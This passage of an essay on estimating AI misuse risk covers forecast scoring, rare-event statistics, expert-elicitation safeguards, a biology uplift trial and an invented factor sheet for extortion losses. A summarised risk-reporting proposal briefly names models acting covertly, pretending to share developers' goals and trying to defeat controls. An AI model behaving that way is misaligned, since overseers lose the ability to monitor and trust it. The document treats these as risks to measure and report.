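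Data on attempts are especially useful for separating intent from capability. A low forecast of successful attacks could mean that few groups will try or that many will try and fail. Failed attempts show that someone was interested, but they can only be counted if defenders notice them.

### Scoring a forecast of intent

The second step of the argument, that an analyst can adjust an estimate to fit any outcome, is true of many estimates because they are vaguely worded. *Value of Precision* (2017) describes a military plan that the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought had about a 30 per cent chance of success. Their written report told President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report later said the phrase was meant to convey "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. Almost any result would have fitted the phrase, even though it described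 a plan's chance of working rather than an enemy's intent. Vague wording can therefore make a judgement about capability just as hard to refute as one about intent.

An analyst can prevent this by naming an event, a deadline and a probability. The Brier score then measures the error. If *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

B = (f − o)².

Lower scores are better. Suppose one analyst gives a probability of 0.8 that a particular gang will try to extort money from a hospital by the end of June, and another gives 0.3.

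| Forecast | Score if the gang tries | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast's quality, because an event with a probability of 0.3 should happen three times in ten. Over a hundred forecasts, an analyst who misjudges what gangs want will tend to have a higher average squared error than one who judges it well. Always answering 0.5 would produce an average of 0.25.

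*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that one intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. Some directly concerned intent, including one that gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. That forecast would have scored 0.01 if neither did and 0.81 if one did.

The average score was 0.074. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. Ninety-four per cent of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50 per cent. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, since events they called likely happened more often than they had said, and events they called unlikely happened less often.

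Mandel and Barnes did not score forecasts about intent separately, so their results don't show that the analysts were equally good at judging it. The questions may also have been easier than ones about criminal groups, whose members and plans are less visible than a government's. But the study does show that an organisation can score judgements about what other people will decide to do.

Mandel and Barnes's earlier study also shows how often vague wording makes forecasts hard to score. The outcome was ambiguous for about 20 per cent of the numerical forecasts, usually because the analysts had not defined the event clearly. When Mandel and Barnes gave these cases intermediate outcomes and included them, the average score rose only to 0.090. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they examined 3,622 forecasts and could code 2,013 of them, translating words such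 as "likely" into numbers. The coded forecasts were again accurate and underconfident. The other 44 per cent could not be coded, so the study could not assess them.

#### A Cold War estimate with two kinds of claim

In 1976 the US government asked outside experts, known as Team B, to challenge its intelligence estimates of the Soviet Union. Team B complained that analysts had neglected evidence about Soviet aims. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* agreed that "soft data", such as the writings of Soviet military commentators, was the core of the evidence about intentions, but warned that it was incomplete, was open to several interpretations, and needed a lot of analysis in combination with hard data.

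Some of Team B's conclusions were easy to check, including a forecast that partly reflected a view of Soviet intentions. According to *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, a hostile opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, the team said that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers capable of striking the United States by 1984. The Soviet Union had deployed 235, less than half the forecast.

Team B also claimed that the Soviet Union was working on a "stealthy" submarine, although it had found no evidence of one. If secrecy can explain every failed search, no failed search counts against such a claim. Of the team's two claims about the Soviet Union, only the one with a number and a date could be proved wrong.

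The bomber figure did not by itself refute Team B's view of Soviet aims, since a hostile government might have run short of money. A Senate committee concluded in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* that outside review was legitimate and that Team B had made some valid criticisms. It also found that the members who assessed Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion.

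### Catastrophes that have not happened

Scoring works much less well for rare disasters. If an event has the same probability *p* every year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest annual probability that 30 quiet years leave open at 95 per cent confidence, we solve

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p = 0.095, or nearly 10 per cent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with an operation. The upper limit is roughly 3/n, or 10 per cent for 30 years. Getting the limit down to 1 per cent would take about 300 years, and by then neither the technology nor the people using it would be the same.

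A quiet period therefore hardly helps us choose between the estimates that analysts argue about. Righetti's model put the annual probability of an epidemic started by an individual or small group at 0.15 per cent before a large improvement in AI and 1.05 per cent after it. The chance of no such epidemic in 30 years would be 96 per cent at the lower rate and 73 per cent at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would be only 57 per cent confident in the lower one after 30 years without an epidemic.

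*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate in the meantime can backfire when someone uses it in a further calculation. It recommends starting from a probability distribution that reflects everything else known about the event, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". One reason the limit can backfire, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, is that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such limits.

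Suppose nobody has attempted a certain attack in 30 years, and all 30 realistic simulations of it have failed. If we use the upper limit of 10% for both the annual chance of an attempt and its chance of success, the estimated risk is 10% × 10% = 1% a year. If we instead use 2.3% for both, the rate that gives an even chance of no attempts in 30 years, or no successes in 30 simulations, the estimate is about 0.05% a year. Using the upper limit for both makes the estimate about 19 times higher.

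The difficulty affects capability as much as intent. An absence of epidemics could mean that many people wanted to cause one but none knew how, or that many knew how but none wanted to. The third step of the argument would therefore rule out any estimate of the total risk, even one based entirely on tests of AI models. A government deciding how tightly to control synthetic DNA cannot wait 300 years for better data, so it has to use estimates that nobody can properly check, but it can give more weight to those whose parts have passed some tests.

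### The same objection to capability

Evaluators can test whether a model solves a hacking exercise, but they have hardly tested how much harm follows when it does. SaferAI's researchers concede that no verifiable data connect benchmark scores to uplift. If an analyst predicts more crime from a higher score and attacks don't increase, the analyst can say that criminals may have been slow to adopt the model, defenders may have adapted or victims may not have reported the attacks. Each explanation may be true, but an analyst who accepts whichever one is convenient makes the capability estimate unfalsifiable too.

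A decision about safeguards depends on an estimate of intent even when the assessment leaves intent out. In the extortion example, a model that doubles the success rate adds $500,000 of harm a year for each group, so a safeguard that costs $30 million a year and prevents the whole increase is worth buying only if there are at least 60 groups. If the company is weighing costs against harm, its decision implies a judgment about whether at least 60 groups will attack. But its report may never mention the number of groups, and then nobody can check later whether the number was right.

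Capability thresholds also depend on judgements about intent. Frontier safety policies concentrate on hacking and weapons of mass destruction partly because AI developers believe somebody would want to use a model for those purposes.

### What the objection gets right

Some estimates of intent deserve the criticism. "Criminals have shown limited interest in this capability" gives no number, no period and no definition of interest, so its author can defend it after almost any event. It should not cancel out the result of a well-designed capability test. In the formula for justified weight, *g* is very large for this statement, because nobody can tell how "limited interest" relates to the number of attacks.

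A confident claim that nobody wants to cause an epidemic has a similar weakness, even if it is precise. Past attempts and known plots can make it more or less plausible, but the few people who might want to cause one may leave no trace until they act. An analyst can reasonably use the claim to lower an estimate somewhat, though lowering it close to zero would require much better evidence than anyone has.

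The objection applies most clearly to a sceptic who has an explanation for both attacks and their absence. In a year with no known AI-assisted attacks, the sceptic says criminals have no interest in AI. When an attack occurs, the sceptic says the criminals would have managed without AI, so it doesn't count. Either explanation could be correct in a particular case, but an attack and a year without one cannot both support the sceptic's view.

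Let H be the hypothesis that criminals have little interest in AI, and let A be a confirmed AI-assisted attack in the coming year. The rules of probability require that

P(H) = P(A) × P(H | A) + P(not A) × P(H | not A).

The sceptic's present confidence must equal the average of the possible later levels of confidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose the sceptic is 70 per cent confident of H, thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an attack, and would become 75 per cent confident after a quiet year. Then

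0.70 = 0.20 × P(H | A) + 0.80 × 0.75,

so an attack would have to reduce the sceptic's confidence to 50 per cent. A sceptic who would stay at 70 per cent after an attack has no right to become more confident after a quiet year.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's scepticism was better because it could be tested. They described attackers' adoption of AI as low and cited phishing figures that could have shown otherwise, so the espionage campaign reported in autumn 2025 could count against their view. People who expect the worst also have to let evidence count against them. If they treat an attack as evidence that criminals want AI, they cannot also treat a quiet year as evidence that criminals are hiding their interest.

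## Safeguards for risk analysts

The streetlight effect, anchoring and quantification fixation can distort even estimates that later evidence could prove wrong. Analysts can guard against these errors at every stage, from choosing what to estimate to writing the report. Most of the evidence for these safeguards comes from outside AI, and every safeguard takes time or money.

### Listing the factors first

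Before making an estimate, an analyst can list every factor that affects the harm and mark each one as measured, inferred or assumed. A measured value comes from counting or testing the thing itself, as when an insurer adds up its payments to victims. An inferred value comes from something related, such as a success rate worked out from a benchmark score. An assumed value is not based on data.

The list mainly addresses the streetlight effect, because it shows which factors nobody has studied. The evidence that it helps is indirect. In Fischhoff and colleagues' experiment, people shown an incomplete fault tree barely noticed the missing branches, so the analyst should build the list from the formula rather than from the available data. People also gave a branch more weight when the researchers split it in two. A list with eight rows for hacking skills and one for criminals could therefore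 lead analysts to give hacking skills too much weight, which is the imbalance the list is meant to reveal.

The promotion experiment suggests that putting a value on every factor may also reduce quantification fixation. Making the list takes perhaps an afternoon, but admitting in writing that an important number is a guess is harder.

### Holding back the benchmark score

When experts make the estimates, the analyst can ask about the number of attackers and the state of defences before showing any benchmark scores, so that the scores don't anchor those answers. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) warns that experts may anchor on background information, even on irrelevant quantities in it, and recommends holding it back until each expert has made a first estimate.

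The experts still need to see the score eventually, because it is an informative anchor. Suppose an expert estimates that there are 100 extortion groups, sees the score and raises the estimate to 150. The expert then has to explain why a more capable model would attract 50 more groups, and colleagues can challenge the explanation. This approach adds a round of questions, and some experts may misunderstand the first round without the background data.

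The order of the questions matters too, as some participants noticed when SaferAI's pilot presented its exercises in order of difficulty. Giving each expert a different order would keep the whole panel from drifting in the same direction, though people could still anchor on their previous answer. With five experts and five exercises, a simple rotation puts every exercise in every position once. But with varied orders, the experts cannot discuss an exercise until everyone has reached it.

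### Asking why a number could be wrong

Telling people about anchoring does little to prevent it. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) cite earlier experiments in which even warning people about the bias and its direction did not reduce it. They instead tested asking people for reasons the anchor might be wrong.

An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 German car mechanics and dealers and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He told some of them that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and told the others about 5,000. He also told half of the experts that a friend thought the lower figure was too low, or the higher one too high, and asked for arguments against it. All of them then valued the car. The table gives their average valuations and the resulting anchoring scores.

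| | Valuation after hearing 2,800 | Valuation after hearing 5,000 | Difference | Anchoring score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for reasons | 2,520 marks | 3,563 marks | 1,043 marks | 47% |
| Request for reasons against the price | 2,783 marks | 3,130 marks | 347 marks | 16% |

Asking experts a single question reduced the anchoring effect by two-thirds, but each of the four conditions had only 15 experts, so the true reduction could be quite different. The result fits the selective-recall explanation of anchoring, because the question makes people think of facts they would otherwise overlook.

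Listing reasons can introduce its own bias. In a second experiment, 31 students estimated the chances of two German politicians. Their estimates rose when they listed reasons for a high probability and fell when they listed reasons for a low one, whichever anchor they had seen. If every expert on a panel explains why a benchmark score exaggerates the threat, the panel's estimates will probably fall even if nobody was anchored. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that the technique can make an accurate judgement less accurate.

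A panel should therefore also ask why the score might understate the threat, for example because attackers can give the model tools that the test did not allow. This takes a few minutes per question, so it is one of the quickest safeguards. But the experiment used a car owner's guess, which contains little information about the car's value, whereas a benchmark score is real evidence. The experiment therefore does not show whether the technique would remove only a score's excess influence or some of its legitimate influence as well.

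### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol combines several of these safeguards. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate", and it grew out of the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions. A panel estimating the number of extortion groups would use it as follows:

1. An organiser recruits experts with varied backgrounds and explains exactly what counts as a group.
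2. Each expert investigates the question and privately gives the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number, a best guess and a level of confidence that the range contains the truth.
3. A facilitator shows the experts one another's answers and leads a discussion of the evidence and of any different readings of the question. They do not have to agree.
4. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
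5. An analyst aggregates the second estimates mathematically.

For the probability of a single event, experts give the lowest value, the highest value and their best guess, but no level of confidence. Hemming and colleagues put the extremes first so that experts consider the evidence for them before they can anchor on a best guess. When experts do give a confidence level with their ranges, others can check it. If an expert is 80 per cent confident in each of ten similar ranges, about eight of them should contain the truth.

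*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which used the IDEA protocol to judge whether social science findings would hold up, notes that the protocol helps prevent dominant members from swaying a group. In a case study on natural resource management, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) found that groups' combined estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and that the discussion and second round improved the estimates further. This is good evidence for using the protocol instead of asking one expert, but the study did not cover criminals or AI.

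The protocol is slow. Hemming and colleagues allow between two weeks and four months for preparation, then two to six weeks to collect up to 30 estimates from one group. They also advise against asking more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work.

#### What the protocol does not prevent

The protocol does not prevent a streetlight effect in the choice of questions. If the organiser asks only how hacking skill affects crime, a careful panel will answer that without considering how arrests would affect it. Vague questions also cause problems, as they did in SaferAI's pilot.

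Experts can anchor on one another's numbers during the discussion, because the facilitator shows everyone's numbers before the second estimate. Averaging cancels errors that differ between experts, but not errors they share. If they all read the same three reports about ransomware, a larger panel will make their average look more certain without making it more accurate.

The method used to average experts' estimates can matter as much as their discussion. Suppose three experts estimate that there are 50, 100 and 1,000 groups. The ordinary mean is 383, while the geometric mean, which suits quantities that people misjudge by large multiples, is 171. If each group causes $500,000 of harm a year, as in the base case, the annual total is about $192 million using the ordinary mean and $85 million using the geometric mean. The analyst should choose the method before seeing the estimates.

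### Varying what nobody has measured

After making the estimates, the analyst can vary each unmeasured factor across its plausible range and check whether the decision changes. Reporting the resulting range instead of one figure also helps keep a precise benchmark score from making the whole estimate look precise, though readers find a range harder to act on. SaferAI's researchers published specific figures for their cyber models so that experts could see exactly where they disagreed, but Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

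Analysts can use the same exercise to decide where to spend research money next, which is the most direct remedy for the streetlight effect. Suppose a new model raises the success rate of extortion from 0.05 to 0.10, and a $30 million safeguard would prevent all the harm it adds. If companies keep their current defences, which has a 75 per cent chance, the model adds $50 million of harm. If they improve their defences, which has a 25 per cent chance, the rate falls to 0.06 and the model adds only $10 million. The average added harm is $40 million, so the safeguard is worth buying, with an average net benefit of $10 million.

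A study that showed in advance how companies would respond would make it possible to skip the safeguard when it wasn't needed. The net benefit would then be $20 million three-quarters of the time and zero otherwise, or $15 million on average. That is $5 million more than the average without the study, so the study is worth up to $5 million.

Suppose a larger benchmark could show whether the success rate without better defences would be 0.09 or 0.11. The average added harm would be $32.5 million at 0.09 and $47.5 million at 0.11. The safeguard is worth buying in either case, so even a perfectly accurate benchmark would have no value for this decision.

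This calculation needs a probability for each response, and those probabilities may be guesses. It also measures the benefit to everyone, so companies may free-ride and leave governments to fund the study.

### Replacing a benchmark with a direct test

A direct test narrows the gap between what researchers measure and what an analyst wants to know. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public example in biology, a trial with 153 novices. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in the summer of 2025.

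The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their own methods and materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

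Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete all three tasks, but only 6.6 and 5.2 per cent did.

The trial also suggested why models that scored well on written tests helped novices so little. Models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to spot the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A benchmark that gives expert questions directly to a model cannot reveal such problems, because no novice takes part.

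Experts also misjudged the baseline. They had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55 per cent of the internet group managed it. An analyst who tested only the AI group, where 69 per cent succeeded, might have credited the models with something most novices could do without them.

#### What the trial could not show

The models may still have provided uplift. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

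Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. People with AI also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. An analyst should therefore enter a modest and uncertain uplift rather than zero.

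The trial is still a proxy for an attack, because participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials secretly and never combined the tasks into one continuous project.

The trial's results also became dated quickly. Two new models came out while participants were still in the laboratory, and the paper appeared six months after the work ended. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced AI. Trials like this are too slow to repeat for every model, but an occasional one can show how far to trust the benchmarks that developers run between trials.

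### Reporting the evidence for each factor separately

An analyst who has followed all these steps can still mislead readers by covering capability in detail and everything else in a paragraph. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, April 2026) offers a way to avoid this. The proposal, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers the models that AI companies use internally, often before release, and is meant to help those companies comply with laws in California and New York and with an EU code of practice.

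The proposal covers both the danger that a model misbehaves on its own initiative and the danger that an employee misuses or steals a model. For each danger, the company would present separate evidence on three factors.

| Factor | Evidence about a model | Evidence about an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Benchmarks, research and hacking skills, ability to act covertly | Uplift compared with public models, ability to get round safeguards |
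| Motive | Tests that appear to offer an unwatched chance to misbehave, past incidents | Background checks, security violations, numbers of people flagged |
| Opportunity | Permissions, monitoring, attempts to defeat the controls | Access lists, monitoring, tests of security |

Means corresponds roughly to capability, while motive covers an employee's intent or a model's propensity, and opportunity covers access and many of the defences. A benchmark score can therefore support a conclusion about means, but not one about motive.

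Companies would also have to give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, put limits on their uncertainty where possible, and explain any evidence they left out. Delaney and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which skipped some sabotage tests on GPT-5 and explained that the model's limited ability to act independently made them unnecessary. Such explanations let readers distinguish a deliberate omission from an oversight, which the people looking at incomplete fault trees could not do.

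Evidence about motive would remain weak. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes pretend to share their developers' goals and that foreign agents are difficult to catch. They still expect motive to become the most important part of the argument in the long run, because highly capable models with broad access will have the means and opportunity to cause harm.

Separating the factors can also make them look independent when they aren't. Suppose 10 per cent of a company's 1,000 employees have the skills to steal a model, 10 per cent have the necessary access and 1 per cent would like to do it. Multiplying the three shares by the number of employees gives an expected 0.1 employees with all three. But a spy with the right skills may have joined the company to gain access, so there could easily be one.

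Quantification fixation, the tendency to give too much weight to numbers, could return if the section on means contains benchmark percentages and the section on motive contains only prose. The proposal would also take a lot of staff time because it calls for reports at least every three months. The material on employees would stay confidential, so only regulators could check it.

### A factor sheet for the extortion example

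A factor sheet puts the list, the ranges and the sources in one place. The sheet below covers the $50 million base case and has four more rows for the effect of a new AI model. All the entries are invented. The ranges in the first four rows are narrower than those used earlier for the same factors, on the assumption that the analyst has since collected the evidence described.

| Factor | Value and range | Status | Source | Observation that would change it |
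|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 (33 to 300) | Inferred | Two security firms' counts | Police seize a criminal forum and identify 400 groups |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 (5 to 20) | Inferred | Leaked messages from one group | Messages from two other groups show 30 attempts each |
| Success rate without AI | 0.05 (0.033 to 0.075) | Measured | An insurer's records of attacks on its customers | A second insurer finds a rate of 0.10 |
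| Harm per success | $1 million ($330,000 to $3 million) | Measured | The same insurer's claims | A survey finds that uninsured victims lose much less |
| Success rate with AI | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.15) | Inferred | A hacking benchmark and an expert panel | A trial on realistic networks finds no uplift |
| Attempts with access to the model | 100% (40% to 100%) | Assumed | None | Testers rarely get past the safeguards |
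| New groups attracted by AI | 0 (0 to 50) | Assumed | None | Forum adverts for AI operators double |
| Success rate after defenders respond | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.10) | Assumed | None | Companies start installing patches within days |

Without the sheet, the headline might be "AI will double extortion losses to $100 million a year". The sheet shows that this estimate depends on three unsourced assumptions: every attacker can use the model, no new groups appear, and defenders do nothing.

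The baseline is uncertain too. If the first four ranges each have a 90 per cent chance of containing the truth, and the errors are independent and lognormal, current losses are between about $9 million and $290 million. Multiplying the four lowest values gives $2 million and multiplying the four highest gives $1.35 billion, but that range is too wide because the four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

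The next table changes one of the AI entries at a time and keeps the rest of the sheet at its central values.

| Entry | Annual losses with the model |
|---|---|
| Success rate with AI | $70 million to $150 million |
| Access to the model | $70 million to $100 million |
| New groups | $100 million to $150 million |
| Defender response | $60 million to $100 million |

A more honest headline would be: "Extortion costs about $50 million a year, though the true figure could be from $9 million to $290 million. The new model will probably increase losses by 20 to 200 per cent, depending on how well it works in real attacks, who can use it and how companies respond." The 20 to 200 per cent range still leaves out some combinations. For example, if 50 new groups appeared and the success rate reached 0.15, losses would be $225 million.

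The table also helps in deciding whether to buy the $30 million safeguard, which is worthwhile if losses with the model exceed $80 million. Uncertainty about new groups does not affect the decision, because more groups would only strengthen the case for buying. Any of the other three entries could reverse the decision, so research on them should be funded first. The safeguard is not worth its cost if there are fewer than 60 existing groups.

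### How the safeguards can fail

The slower safeguards may not fit the time available. Delaney and colleagues want a company to issue a full update within 14 days if new evidence seriously undermines its argument that a model is safe to use internally. But even the fastest version of the IDEA protocol takes about four weeks, including preparation. A company could save time by asking experts in advance what they would conclude from various possible scores, though asking might prompt them to change their estimates.

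A factor sheet also gives a company more places to make convenient adjustments. Reducing each of the four base-case values by 20 per cent turns $50 million into about $20 million, though each change looks minor on its own. Committing to the entries before the test results arrive makes such adjustments harder. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began. After the laboratory work ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI, they lowered one threshold for success and reported the change. An analyst can similarly record every revision to a factor sheet.

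Any of these steps can become a formality with repetition. An expert who has to give reasons against every number may paste in the same two sentences each time, which would not protect the organisation against anchoring even though the form is complete.

Analysts are especially likely to invent precision when they estimate intent, because a blank cell in a factor sheet looks like unfinished work. The sheet above gives a range of 0 to 50 new groups with no source. If a manager copies the range into a summary and drops the word "assumed", it will look as reliable as the insurer's records. Giving a range instead of a single figure does not solve this, since Chang and colleagues found that ranges attracted extra weight too. Until there is evidence, the analyst could show the losses with 0, 50 and 200 new groups ($100 million, $150 million and $300 million) and state beside them that none is a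 forecast.
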